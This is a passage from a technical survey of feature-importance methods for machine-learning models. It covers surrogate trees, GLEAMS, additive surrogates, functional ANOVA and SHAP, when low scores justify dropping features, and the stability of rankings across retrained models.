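Ibrahim and colleagues developed GAM instead of using surrogates because, they argued, surrogates can fail to capture the interactions that a neural network has learned, and because they produce a single explanation for everybody. These objections apply to the linear surrogate in the switch example, but not to the exact trees, which represent the interaction and give different explanations for G = 0 and G = 1.

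A tree can do this more compactly if each leaf contains a linear model instead of a constant. The algorithm then searches for splits that make the linear models fit better. In the switch example, one split on G is enough, with "the output is A" on one side and "the output is B" on the other. These are the same two groups that GAM found, but the tree also includes the rule that separates them.

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compared four such algorithms: SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree. One of their simulations resembles the switch. The slope of a feature x₂ depends on a yes-or-no feature x₃ and on whether x₁ is above its average, so four regions describe the function completely. As surrogates for a boosted-tree model, SLIM and GUIDE split on x₁ and x₃ and used exactly four regions in all 100 runs.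 MOB and CTree tended to split on x₂ itself, which took many more regions and still gave lower fidelity. An analyst who inferred feature importance from those splits would have missed the features that control the slope.

Smooth interactions are harder for all four. When the function was x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃ and the surrogates imitated a linear model that included the interaction, two regions gave a held-out R² of 0.96, but raising it to 0.999 took about 16. A reader can't easily take in 16 linear models, and the product x₂x₃ is simpler than any of these trees. So Ibrahim and colleagues' objection still partly holds for smooth interactions, where a surrogate can't be both faithful and short. GAM has the same problem, since it too has to divide a gradual change into a few groups.

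### GLEAMS

Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024), in *GLEAMS*, use a partition of this kind to get local and global scores from the same surrogate. Their method assumes that every feature is continuous and has a known range, so the possible inputs form a box. It works as follows:

1. Spread points evenly over the box with a Sobol sequence, a standard way to fill a space without large gaps, and run the model on each point.
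2. Fit a linear model to the points.
3. If its R² is below 0.95, sort the points by each feature in turn and add up the linear model's errors, weighted by the feature values. A large running total means that the slopes change along that feature. Split where the total is largest.
4. Repeat within each part until the fit is good enough or too few points remain.

The local attribution of a row is the list of slopes in its part of the box. The global score of feature j is the average size of its slope, weighted by volume:

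Iⱼ = Σ [V(R) / V(box)] × |βⱼ(R)|,

where the sum runs over the parts R, V is volume and βⱼ(R) is the slope for feature j in R. Once the surrogate exists, explaining a new row takes no further runs of the model. The partition also shows the region in which an explanation applies, which LIME does not.

To apply GLEAMS to the switch example, let A and B range from −1 to 1 and G from 0 to 1. With enough points, the method cuts the box into four equal slices along G. From the first slice to the last, A's slope falls from 0.875 to 0.125 and B's rises from 0.125 to 0.875, while G's slope is zero in all four. The global scores are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and, again, 0 for G. The split rule correctly identifies G as the feature that changes the others' effects, but the scores don't account for the splits.

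A and B tie because GLEAMS weights the parts by volume rather than by the number of people in them. Values of G near 0 and near 1 take up equal space in the box, although G is 0 for three quarters of the population. Weighting each part by its share of real rows would fix this with almost no extra computation. The scores also depend on units, because the formula averages raw slopes. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its score by 1,000, so features need rescaling before ranking.

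Visani and colleagues first confirmed that GLEAMS recovers models that are linear within rectangular regions. They then compared it with LIME, SHAP and partial dependence, which tracks the average output as one feature varies, on data about wine, house prices and Parkinson's disease. In one test, they trained models on only some of the features and measured what share of those features each method ranked at the top. The share was 69 to 100 percent for SHAP and 50 to 77 percent for GLEAMS. Another test correlated the size of each attribution with how much the output changes when the feature moves across its range. For neural networks, GLEAMS did slightly better than SHAP on wine (0.85 against 0.78) but much worse on house prices (0.24 against 0.81) and Parkinson's disease (0.36 against 0.71).

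The GLEAMS paper describes its method as on par with the state of the art, which is generous given these results. It attributes the weaker results to the larger number of features, which makes the box harder to cover, and says more points should help. Both tests also score attributions row by row, so they provide no direct evidence about the volume-weighted global score.

### Additive surrogates

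Another kind of surrogate keeps one explanation for everybody but replaces each straight line with a curve. It has the form

g(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + … + h_d(x_d),

which is a generalized additive model trained on the complex model's outputs. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, built such surrogates for neural networks, using splines or small boosted trees for the curves. A feature's importance can be the average height of its curve, ignoring sign, but the curve itself shows more. In a credit model, they found that the predicted score rose with the number of months since the applicant's last new account, when it should have fallen. They checked the network directly, and its output did rise with this feature for 70 percent of the applicants.

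To test whether the curves follow the model, Tan and colleagues added 1 to the number of bike rentals whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, then retrained the network. The surrogate's humidity curve gained a bump of the right height in that range.

The curves capture each interaction only as an average over the other features. In one simulation, the function contained the term x₁x₂, with both features symmetric around zero. For any fixed x₂, this term averages to zero over x₁, so it did not affect x₂'s curve. Another term, |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄|, averages to 1/(2|x₄| + 1) over x₃. This average peaks at x₄ = 0, and the peak appeared in x₄'s curve, but the curve doesn't show that the effect of x₄ depends on x₃.

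How much this matters varies between datasets. On credit data, the additive surrogate classified applicants as well as the network did. On hourly bike rentals, the surrogate was not faithful: the typical gap between it and the network was 0.92, more than twice the network's test error of 0.38. The surrogate probably misses an interaction between the hour and whether it is a working day, since people ride at different times on weekends. *InstaSHAP* reports that an additive model trained on similar data left 17.4 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 6.6 percent for a neural network. Adding a few low-order interactions to the additive model reduced its unexplained variance to 6.2 percent.

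### Functional ANOVA and Shapley values

Functional ANOVA extends the additive form to represent a model exactly. It writes the model as the sum of a constant, one term per feature, one term per pair of features, and so on up to a term for all features together. When the features are independent and each term contains only what the terms with fewer features leave over, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the output. Keeping only the constant and the single-feature terms gives the best additive surrogate.

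The earlier rewriting of the switch example has this form. Its single-feature terms are 0.75A and 0.25B, and its pair terms are −(G − 0.25)A and (G − 0.25)B. Each pair term has a variance of 0.1875, so G interacts equally strongly with A and B, which a single score for G could not show.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that a SHAP value is a feature's own term plus an equal share of every interaction that includes the feature:

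φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ (pair terms with i) + ⅓ Σ (three-way terms with i) + …

For A in the switch example, this gives 0.75a − ½(G − 0.25)a, which matches the SHAP values calculated earlier. The formula holds for marginal and conditional removal, but each produces its own set of terms. Bordt and von Luxburg also prove the converse, that every way of decomposing a model corresponds to a way of removing features.

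If a model has no interactions, its SHAP values are points on its additive curves. With marginal removal, this is true even when the features are correlated. A model with interactions can have the same SHAP values as a different model, so the values alone don't show whether a feature acts by itself.

When features are independent, averaging a feature's SHAP values over all rows where it has the same value removes the interaction terms and leaves the curve of the best additive surrogate. Tan and colleagues compared these averages with surrogates trained directly. On loan data, the error in reproducing the network's output was 4.83 for the averages and 1.71 for the trained surrogate. Correlated features probably explain the difference, because a trained surrogate can adjust its curves to the combinations of feature values that occur in the data.

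Based on this connection, *InstaSHAP* proposes training an additive model and trusting SHAP only if that model matches the complex one. On photographs of 200 bird species, the additive model classified 33 percent correctly and the full network 65 percent, so SHAP values for the network must be compressing a lot of interaction. Failing this check is a good reason for caution, but passing is less conclusive with conditional removal, because correlation alone then creates interaction terms even in a purely additive model, as *InstaSHAP* proves.

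Correlation also makes the terms harder to define and compute. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, require each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its features. They show that the terms can be built from polynomials divided by the density of the features involved, with coefficients estimated by least squares. On six public datasets, single-feature and pair terms reproduced 85 to 99 percent of the variance in the outputs of boosted trees and neural networks. Their theory assumes that every combination of values within the features' ranges can occur, so it does not cover data in which one feature is an exact copy of another or some combinations are impossible, such as being male and pregnant.

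### Whether high fidelity settles the matter

A common argument for surrogates is that if two models give nearly the same outputs, their feature importances must be nearly the same too. Whether this is true depends on how the analyst removes features.

With conditional removal, a feature's mean absolute SHAP value can differ between the model and its surrogate by at most the root-mean-square gap between their outputs. This is because a SHAP value is then an average of differences between two expected outputs, one of which uses one more known feature, and taking such a difference never increases the root-mean-square size of a function. The margin is still wide, at 0.22 standard deviations of the output for an R² of 0.95 and 0.44 for an R² of 0.81, which could easily reorder most of a list of 61 features.

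The margin also applies only to population averages. Suppose G in the switch example equals 1 for only 1 percent of people. The best linear surrogate becomes 0.99A + 0.01B, with an R² of 0.98. But when G = 1 and the two signals disagree, the surrogate's output has the wrong sign. Measuring fidelity separately within groups would reveal this error, but only if the analyst thinks to group people by G.

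With marginal removal, or with importances read directly off the surrogate, the argument fails even at perfect fidelity. In the earlier example, the model outputs A, and column C always equals A. The surrogates "A" and "C" both have an R² of 1 on any held-out data, but "C" gives all the credit to a feature that the model never uses. The two surrogates give different outputs only on invented rows where A and C differ, like those that GLEAMS creates when it fills the whole box. A surrogate fitted to such rows must also imitate the model on impossible inputs, which is the familiar drawback of marginal removal.

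The essay-grading study shows this limit in practice. The neural models read the text, not the 61 features, many of which combine others. For Expression, 90 to 95 percent of the importance among the top 15 features fell on features that a researcher had linked to the grading rubric. For Conventions, which covers grammar and mechanics, the figure was 12 to 18 percent. The Conventions models may still depend on grammar despite the low figure. The feature set measured grammar crudely, with a check for a few patterns of subject-verb agreement, so the forests may have had to use other features that vary with grammar. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore treat the percentages as descriptive and note that a low one can reflect gaps in the features or in the researcher's links to the rubric.

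## Whether a low score means a feature can be dropped

Analysts also use global scores to decide which features to leave out. The usual reasoning runs as follows:

1. The feature's mean absolute SHAP value is close to zero.
2. Therefore the model doesn't use the feature.
3. Therefore the analyst can remove it.

A low score is not enough reason to drop a feature. A feature can score zero even though the model depends on it, and a better model might use a feature that the current one does not.

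Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, list ten scientific studies that rank features by mean absolute SHAP, on subjects including drinking water and concrete. Most focus on the top features, and scientists are careful about deleting the rest. But in a study of wastewater plants, researchers examined only the top 4 of 32 features closely, which left the other 28 out of the analysis even though they stayed in the model.

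### A zero score for a feature the model depends on

Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a case where a low score doesn't mean the model ignores the feature. Their data lie on a ring in the plane, with one feature per axis. The model's output varies with both features, yet the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point on the ring. SHAP with marginal removal combines one row's x₁ with another row's x₂, and many of these combinations fall off the ring. The data don't constrain the model there, so its designer can choose outputs that cancel feature 1's effect in the SHAP calculation.

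Four points are enough to reproduce this. Let (x₁, x₂) be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1) with equal probability, and let the model be

f = x₁ − 4x₁x₂².

In every row, one of the two features is zero, so the second term vanishes and the output is x₁. For the row (1, 0), the output is 1. With nothing revealed, the expected output is 0. Revealing x₁ first changes it to −1, the average of f(1, 0) = 1 and f(1, ±1) = −3, because half of the replacement values for x₂ are ±1. Revealing x₁ after x₂ changes the expected output from 0 to 1. The two changes average to zero, so x₁ gets no credit and x₂ gets all of it.

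If the target is also x₁, the scores are:

| Score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance | 3 | 4 |
| SAGE with marginal removal | −0.5 | 1 |
| LOCO, with the best possible models | 0.5 | 0 |

If an analyst drops x₁ and keeps x₂, the best remaining option is to guess 0 for every row, whereas dropping x₂ does no harm. Only LOCO shows this difference. Computing the other three scores requires running the model on rows like (1, 1), which never occur.

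### Shuffling every column

Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this by also examining the SHAP values on those impossible rows. They define the extended distribution μ*, in which each feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. The extended support is the set of rows that this distribution can produce. In the four-point example, it contains all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1.

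Their first theorem is that the model's output doesn't depend on feature i anywhere on the extended support if and only if φᵢ(x) = 0 at every point x of that support.

The second theorem is about small scores. Suppose that f has outputs between 0 and 1, that there are d features, and that feature i's mean absolute SHAP value, computed and averaged over μ*, is at most ε. Then some function g that doesn't use feature i satisfies

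E[(f(X) − g(X))²] < d²ε, with X drawn from μ*.

To apply this, an analyst shuffles every column of the data independently, uses the shuffled table both as the background data and as the rows to explain, and averages the absolute SHAP values. The SHAP software needs no changes. In the four-point example, a quarter of the shuffled rows have both features at ±1, and in those rows x₁'s SHAP value has magnitude 2. Its score therefore rises from 0 to 0.5, the same as x₂'s.

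The functional ANOVA formula for SHAP values explains why shuffling works. It gives a feature 1/k of each k-way term that includes it. When features are independent, these terms can't cancel across the population, so the mean squared SHAP value is the sum of their variances, each divided by k². The mean squared error from leaving the feature out of the model is the sum of the same variances without the division. Since k is at most d, the number of features, this error is at most d² times the mean squared SHAP value. On correlated rows the terms can cancel, as they do in the four-point example.

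The published bound is very loose. With 20 features and a score of 0.001, it allows a squared error of 0.4, even though always guessing 0.5 would give at most 0.25. The bound is loose partly because the last step of the proof replaces the mean squared SHAP value with the mean absolute SHAP value. If every SHAP value had a size of 0.001, the bound based on squares would be 0.0004. Averaging the squares is therefore better for anyone relying on this guarantee.

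The same result holds for KernelSHAP, which in practice runs its regression on a sample of subsets. The bound becomes d²(ε + η), where η is the gap between the computed average and its limit with unlimited samples. The proof uses only the fact that KernelSHAP's limit is a weighted sum of the values v(S), in which sets containing the feature have non-negative weights and the full set has weight 1/d. It does not compare KernelSHAP with true SHAP values, though Lundberg and Lee had already shown that the full regression returns exact Shapley values. With few samples, individual values can still be far off. But noise that averages to zero tends to raise the mean absolute value, so it is more likely to keep a useless feature from being dropped than to cause a useful one to be dropped.

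### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound for small scores applies to the model on shuffled rows, and only a tiny fraction of those may resemble real rows. Suppose the data lie on a ring so thin that only 1 percent of shuffled rows land on it. The model outputs +1 or −1 on the ring, according to the sign of x₁, and 0 everywhere else. For real rows, x₂ gives no information about the sign of x₁, so the model depends entirely on x₁. Ordinary mean absolute SHAP is about 0.5 for x₁, but the shuffled version is 0.01. The theorem still holds, because a constant 0 matches the model on 99 percent of shuffled rows.

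Each version of the score can therefore miss a dependence that the other detects. An analyst should check that both are low before dropping a feature.

The bound also does not apply to accuracy, before or after retraining. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for selecting features, and offer theirs as a correction for people who already use SHAP to do it.

### How likely the ring is in practice

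Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples with a linear program that searched for the function that depended most on feature 1 while feature 1's SHAP values stayed at zero, and ordinary training doesn't optimize for that. In the four-point example, x₁'s score reaches zero only if the outputs at the four corners are large and have the opposite sign to x₁. If the model continued to output x₁ there, the score would be 0.5. A random forest's score for x₁ would be at least 0.25 in this example, because its outputs are averages of training targets and stay between −1 and 1.

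However, training hardly controls what a model does on inputs unlike its training data, and partial masking may be enough to push a feature below a cutoff. Ewald and colleagues found the cancelling term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ in a trained model, which shows that such models can behave oddly on impossible rows. But that term made useless features look important, which is the opposite error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give no example of a trained model in which a useful feature gets a low score, so how often this happens is unknown. An exact zero by accident seems very unlikely, but checking for the problem takes only one more SHAP run.

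Deliberate masking is a more serious concern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who made an unfair model look fair by exploiting SHAP's use of inputs outside the real data. Shuffling may not help an auditor detect this. If a model discriminates only among realistic applicants, most shuffled rows would fall outside the real data, as with the thin ring, and the discrimination would not show up in them.

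### Three meanings of "unneeded"

A feature may be unneeded because the model ignores it, because it doesn't affect the model's accuracy, or because it is redundant, meaning that no model needs it if the other features are available. A bank's model may use age without being more accurate for it. It may also ignore income because it was poorly trained, although a better model would use it. Removing an ignored feature leaves the current model unchanged, but only redundancy justifies leaving the feature out of future models.

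The minimal axiom of Reyero Lobo and colleagues is about redundancy: a score should be zero exactly when the feature is redundant. Under their assumption about noise, those are also the features that the best possible predictor can ignore. For a trained model, the meanings come apart:

| Score that equals zero | Meaning for the best predictor | Meaning for a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Redundant | Shuffling the feature doesn't change accuracy |
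| Conditional permutation importance | Redundant | Replacing it with plausible values doesn't change accuracy |
| LOCO | Redundant | A retrained model is equally accurate without it |
| SAGE, conditional removal | Redundant, and no help to any subset of the others | Any gains and losses in accuracy cancel |
| SAGE, marginal removal | Redundant if features are independent | Any gains and losses in accuracy cancel |
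| Mean absolute SHAP on shuffled rows | The model ignores it | The model ignores it |

Conditional SAGE fails the axiom by crediting redundant features, which can lead someone to keep more features than necessary. But for the best predictor, adding a feature never raises the expected loss, so a score of zero means that the feature never helps and can be dropped safely.

Marginal SAGE has the opposite problem, since a feature can score zero without being redundant when features are correlated. Reyero Lobo and colleagues list it among the scores that satisfy the axiom, but their proof shows only that redundant features score zero. If the 4 in the four-point model becomes 2√2, the model still predicts the target perfectly, and x₁'s marginal SAGE score is exactly zero even though x₁ is the target.

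Reyero Lobo and colleagues support their view that trained models learn to ignore redundant features with a simulation of 5,000 rows and ten features, in which neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.6. When they used a gradient boosting model, permutation importance, LOCO and marginal SAGE were all about zero for an irrelevant feature, but conditional SAGE was not. Ewald and colleagues found their cancelling term between features that were nearly copies of each other, with a correlation above 0.999. Both results can be right, because when two columns are almost identical, training does little to make a model rely on only one of them.

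LOCO's meaning also depends on how well both models are trained. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, compare its value for two fitted models with its value for the best possible ones. Under squared error, the difference is

‖f₋ⱼ − f₋ⱼ*‖² − ‖f − f*‖²,

where f and f₋ⱼ are the fitted models with and without feature j, the stars mark the best possible versions, and ‖·‖² is the mean squared gap. Suppose a feature is really worth 0.05. If the full model is 0.05 further from its optimum than the smaller model is from its own, LOCO will be zero. This could easily happen when there are many features and few rows.

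### Duplicate features and joint removal

Even with perfect models, dropping every feature with a LOCO score of zero can increase the error. Suppose the target is x₁, with a variance of 1, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Each has a LOCO score of zero, but dropping both raises the squared error by 1.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggest filtering out repeated features first. Their bike-rental example may break this assumption. They argue that the year is unimportant because its value is zero on every score they count as satisfying the axiom. But they follow Ewald and colleagues, whose version of the data includes the number of days since the start of 2011, which determines the year. If Reyero Lobo and colleagues also include this day count, the year is redundant only while the day count stays in the model.

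Near-copies cause almost the same problem. In a simulation from *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022), the target is x₁ + x₂, and x₃ is x₁ plus noise with a variance of 0.01. The other features have a variance of 1. With the best possible predictors, LOCO is 1 for x₂ but only 0.0099 for x₁, although the two affect the target equally. The paper proposes as an axiom that adding a redundant feature shouldn't change the importance of the others, which rules this result out. The axiom suits a scientist who wants to know what the target depends on, but the low score is more useful to someone deciding which measurements to pay for, provided they drop only one of x₁ and x₃.

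Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call the low score "correlation distortion". They recommend dividing LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In this simulation, that part is 0.0099, the same as x₁'s LOCO score, so the score returns to 1. For exact copies, the formula becomes 0/0.

Dropping every feature with a low Shapley value can also discard important information. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider d identical features and a target that depends on one of them with weight β. If each feature has variance 1, each one's Shapley value is β²/d. With 50 identical features, each gets 2 percent of the credit, so an analyst who drops everything below 5 percent loses the whole signal.

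An exact zero is a safer reason to drop features under some scores than under others. If several features have conditional SAGE scores of zero for the best predictor, an analyst can drop them together, because none of them improves prediction when added to any subset of the other features. If several features have SHAP values of zero throughout the extended support, the current model's output does not depend on them, individually or jointly.

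For other scores, the analyst has to test the features as a group by retraining without all of them. Zhao and Williamson extend LOCO to groups, including groups that share features. But the group has to contain all the substitutes. In *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021), two strongly dependent groups of features each had a score near zero when the model was retrained without that group. Adding the second of them to the model improved the loss by more than 0.001 in only 15 of 100 runs. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) recommends group scores as a partial remedy for correlation, but warns that finding the groups from the same data can make the usual confidence intervals unreliable.

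Removing features together can also do less harm than their separate scores suggest. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) shows that the joint importance of two features with opposing effects falls to zero as their correlation approaches 1. Likewise, deleting all of Ewald and colleagues' cancelling term changes almost nothing on real rows.

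## Whether a ranking survives retraining and resampling

An analyst can repeat the same procedure and get a different ranking because the average covers different rows, the explainer draws different random samples, or retraining produces a different model that is just as accurate.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compared these sources on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They call a pair unstable if more than 10 percent of runs reverse its usual order. When they explained one neural network 20 times with Kernel SHAP, drawing new background rows each time, 47 pairs were unstable with 50 background rows and 18 with 200. When they explained 20 separately trained networks, 380 pairs were unstable. For boosted trees, 102 pairs were unstable across 50 models with the same training and test rows, and 162 when each model had its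 own split of the data.

More rows and more draws reduce the noise from sampling. They do nothing about differences between models, which seem to be the larger problem.

### Significance tests for ranks

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, provide a test for sampling noise. It needs an estimated score and a standard error for each feature. To verify first place, the analyst compares the top feature with each of the others, and computes how often it would win by this much if the other feature's true score were at least as high. The calculation assumes that the top feature did come first, which corrects for picking the winner after seeing the scores. If the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the test at the 5 percent level reduces to

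(φ₁ − φ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ≥ 1.96,

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the two highest scores and s₁ and s₂ their standard errors. The analyst then tests second place against everything below it, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The chance that all the verified ranks are correct is at least 95 percent. A variant checks only that the right features are in the top K, in whatever order.

In the switch example, suppose the analyst estimates mean absolute SHAP from a random sample of rows. The absolute SHAP values of B and G have variances of 0.047 and 0.059, so the gap of 0.0625 between their scores reaches the cutoff at about 104 rows. Only about half of samples that size would pass. The formula treats the two scores as independent, but both features have larger absolute SHAP values when G = 1. A test on the row-by-row differences accounts for this and needs only 58 rows. When scores move in opposite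 directions, the formula passes rankings too easily.

Goldwasser and Hooker tried the test on SHAP values for single predictions, using neural networks trained on five datasets. They explained 30 inputs per dataset 50 times each, and the error rate never exceeded the chosen level. But on German credit data, the test at the 5 percent level could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. Global scores average over many rows, so they should usually be less noisy.

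Drawing more samples and repeating a failed test until it passes inflates the error rate. One of their algorithms, SPRT-SHAP, uses a sequential test designed for repeated checks, but it tends to need more samples. Another, StableSHAP, discards the samples for the two features it could not separate, estimates how many it needs and draws new ones. It needs few samples when a feature's rank is clear. For one person in the census data, it never went beyond the initial 100 samples for marital status, which clearly ranked first. Its guarantee is doubtful for near-ties because each new test is another chance to make a mistake, but its error rates stayed within the chosen level in the experiments.

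### Adding direction and uncertainty

A verified rank still doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. *φ-Table* proposes adding this information to the usual list of SHAP scores:

1. Rank the features by mean absolute SHAP and keep the top k.
2. Put these features and the model's outputs on a common scale, and fit a linear regression that predicts the outputs from the features.
3. Report each feature's SHAP score next to its coefficient, with a 95 percent interval and a p-value.
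4. Report the regression's R² as its fidelity to the model.
5. Resample the rows, refit the regression and record how far the coefficients move.

The last step gives a stability score, the average of 1/(1 + D), where D is the distance moved divided by the size of the original coefficients. A score of 1 means no movement. For a random forest that predicts California house prices, the table is:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Coefficient | 95% interval | Stability |
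|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 | 0.990 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 | 0.149 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 | 0.980 |
| Longitude | 0.099 | −0.574 | −0.606 to −0.541 | 0.979 |
| House age | 0.081 | 0.146 | 0.133 to 0.158 | 0.968 |

Average occupancy ranks second but has no clear direction, and its interval is probably too narrow. If the score for a single feature follows the same formula, a stability of 0.149 means that the coefficient moved by at least 0.16 on average, more than three times its standard error of 0.048. The intervals were also less reliable on this dataset in a separate experiment with generated targets. They contained the full-data coefficients at least 97 percent of the time on six other datasets, but only 75 percent on California housing.

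In the switch example, the regression is the earlier linear surrogate, which gives G a weight of about zero and has a fidelity of 0.625. G's stability score would be low however many rows the analyst had, because D divides by a coefficient close to zero. A narrow interval around zero would rule out a shortage of data as the cause.

How much the extra columns add depends on the dataset. For random forests trained on the original targets, all the top features had a clear direction in the power-plant data, but 36 percent of them had none in the bike-sharing data, where the regression explained only 40 percent of the variance in the outputs.

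The φ-table has a stability column but doesn't test whether the feature ranking is stable. The procedure selects the features once, keeps the same model and resamples rows only to refit the regression, and its intervals don't account for the selection. An analyst could recompute the SHAP ranks on the same resampled rows with almost no extra computation, since the SHAP values already exist. That would show how the ranking depends on the rows, but not how it changes when the model is retrained.

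### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues consider three properties that people might want from a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's attributions give j the higher score.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

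Suppose training could produce a model f that gives j the higher score and a model f′ that gives k the higher score. Then no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking has to put one of the two first, say j. If the ranking is stable, j also comes first for f′. But f′ gives k the higher score, so the ranking isn't faithful to f′. The same argument works if k comes first.

The earlier models "A" and "C" are a simple case. Column C always equals column A, but marginal removal assigns all the credit to a different column in each model.

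Caraker and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof is short because most of the conclusion is already contained in the assumption, which they call the Rashomon property after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts. The property holds if two features are interchangeable in the data and some model scores them unequally, because swapping that model's two inputs gives another model with the same expected loss and the opposite ranking of the two features.

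That argument doesn't rely on correlation between features. Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as a way to escape the theorem, but two independent features with equal effects can also swap ranks between training runs. Correlation makes the disagreement larger. Two nearly perfect models must both give the independent features nearly equal scores, but if the features are copies, each model can assign all the importance to a different copy.

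Correlation between two features isn't enough on its own to make their ranking unstable. In data from the lender Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age is about three times as important, and their order never changed. In simulations with a correlation of 0.5, the order reversed half the time when the two features had equal effects and never when their effects differed by 0.2. For the same difference and a correlation of 0.9, the paper gives two incompatible figures for how often the order reversed, 48 percent and 0 percent.

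The theorem still applies with conditional removal when features are interchangeable but not identical, but the reversals matter less. Let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal features with a correlation of 0.98, and let the model output x₁. Mean absolute SHAP is 0.80 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ with marginal removal, but 0.42 and 0.39 with conditional removal. A model that outputs x₂ would reverse the order in both cases, but with conditional removal the two values differ by only about 0.03.

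### The paper's numerical results

The theorem itself needs only two models that disagree. The numbers that accompany it need more:

- The claim that a ranking is a coin flip requires interchangeable features and a training procedure that treats them alike.
- For boosted trees, the paper derives that the favored feature of a correlated pair gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the score of the other, where ρ is their correlation. This assumes a particular number of splits for each feature and scores proportional to those numbers.
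- For lasso, a linear model that sets some weights to zero, the paper gives an infinite ratio at any positive correlation. This assumes that lasso keeps only one feature from each correlated group, but when the correlation is weak and both features matter, it often keeps both.
- The result that averaging over models gives interchangeable features exactly equal scores assumes that each of them is the favored one equally often.

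At a correlation of 0.9, the formula for boosted trees predicts a ratio of 5.3, but the measured ratios of split counts were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. Caraker and colleagues fit the shallowest trees better by adding a constant, and describe the numerical bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. The Lean proof shows that the formula follows from the assumptions, but not that real boosted trees satisfy them.

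### How common the instability is

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10 percent of the models reversed the usual order of at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. Fifty-two datasets, or 68 percent, were unstable. The share was 35 percent among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent among the rest.

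One pair near the bottom of the ranking is enough for a dataset to count toward the 68 percent, so the figure doesn't mean that the most important feature changed in that many datasets, although the paper's introduction says it did. Larger datasets have more pairs, which probably explains part of the difference between 35 and 93 percent.

The survey gives 68 percent as a lower bound, because 20 models would catch a pair with a true reversal rate of 10 percent only about a third of the time. But it can also overcount. A pair with a true rate of 5 percent has a 7.5 percent chance of being counted, so a dataset with dozens of such pairs would probably count as unstable by chance. The survey is good evidence that some ranks often change, but one of the top three or five features would be more useful.

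### Averaging SHAP over many models

Their remedy, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), gives up completeness. The analyst trains about 25 models, computes mean absolute SHAP for each and averages the scores. For every pair of features, the analyst then computes

Z = |average gap| / (standard deviation of the gap / √M),

where M is the number of models, and reports a tie if Z is below 1.96. On simulated data with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced reversals within correlated groups from between 16 and 19 percent to between 3 and 4 percent.

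Some pairs need many more models. The hardest pair in the breast cancer data is "worst perimeter" and "worst area", two measures of tumor cell size with a correlation of 0.98. Single models reversed their order 45 percent of the time, and averages of 25 models still did so 30 percent of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals for averages of 50, but they had only 50 models, so each average probably used the same ones. By their formula, reducing the rate to 5 percent takes about 120 models.

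The two features' scores can be far apart in individual models, even though their averages, 0.940 and 0.901, are so close that reporting a tie seems sensible. The figures in the paper imply that the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.26, more than a quarter of either average.

Passing the test means that the order of the two features' averages across models is fairly certain, but a single model may still reverse it. Caraker and colleagues treat the order as stable even in a single model, yet by their formula a new model reverses it with probability Φ(−Z/√M), where Φ is the normal distribution function. For a pair exactly at the cutoff, that is 19 percent with 5 models and 35 percent with 25. A pair may fail only because there are too few models, since any real difference becomes significant with enough of them. An analyst could avoid this by deciding in advance how small a gap counts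 as a tie.

### When a new model deserves a new ranking

If a retrained model relies on C instead of A, its ranking should change. On this view, instability is not a fault in the explanation, and only claims about the data need to be stable. Caraker and colleagues largely agree. They require faithfulness when explaining one model and stability when describing what models of that kind learn. They also note that a deployed model has a single, reproducible ranking. So whether stability matters depends on how someone will use the ranking.

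An auditor of a deployed model needs a ranking faithful to that model. If the model happens to rely on zip code instead of income, it has scored real applicants by zip code, and an average over 25 other models could hide this by ranking the two features as tied. Caraker and colleagues argue that auditing a single model for discrimination amounts to flipping a coin when features are correlated. This is true for conclusions about the training procedure, but two auditors who examine the same deployed model with the same method and enough samples will agree.

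Stability matters to an auditor if the bank keeps retraining. In a simulation with 25 credit models and five correlated income features, 43 percent of the 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for rejection depending on the model. Each reason could be correct for its model, but a regulator would want to know that the choice between them was arbitrary.

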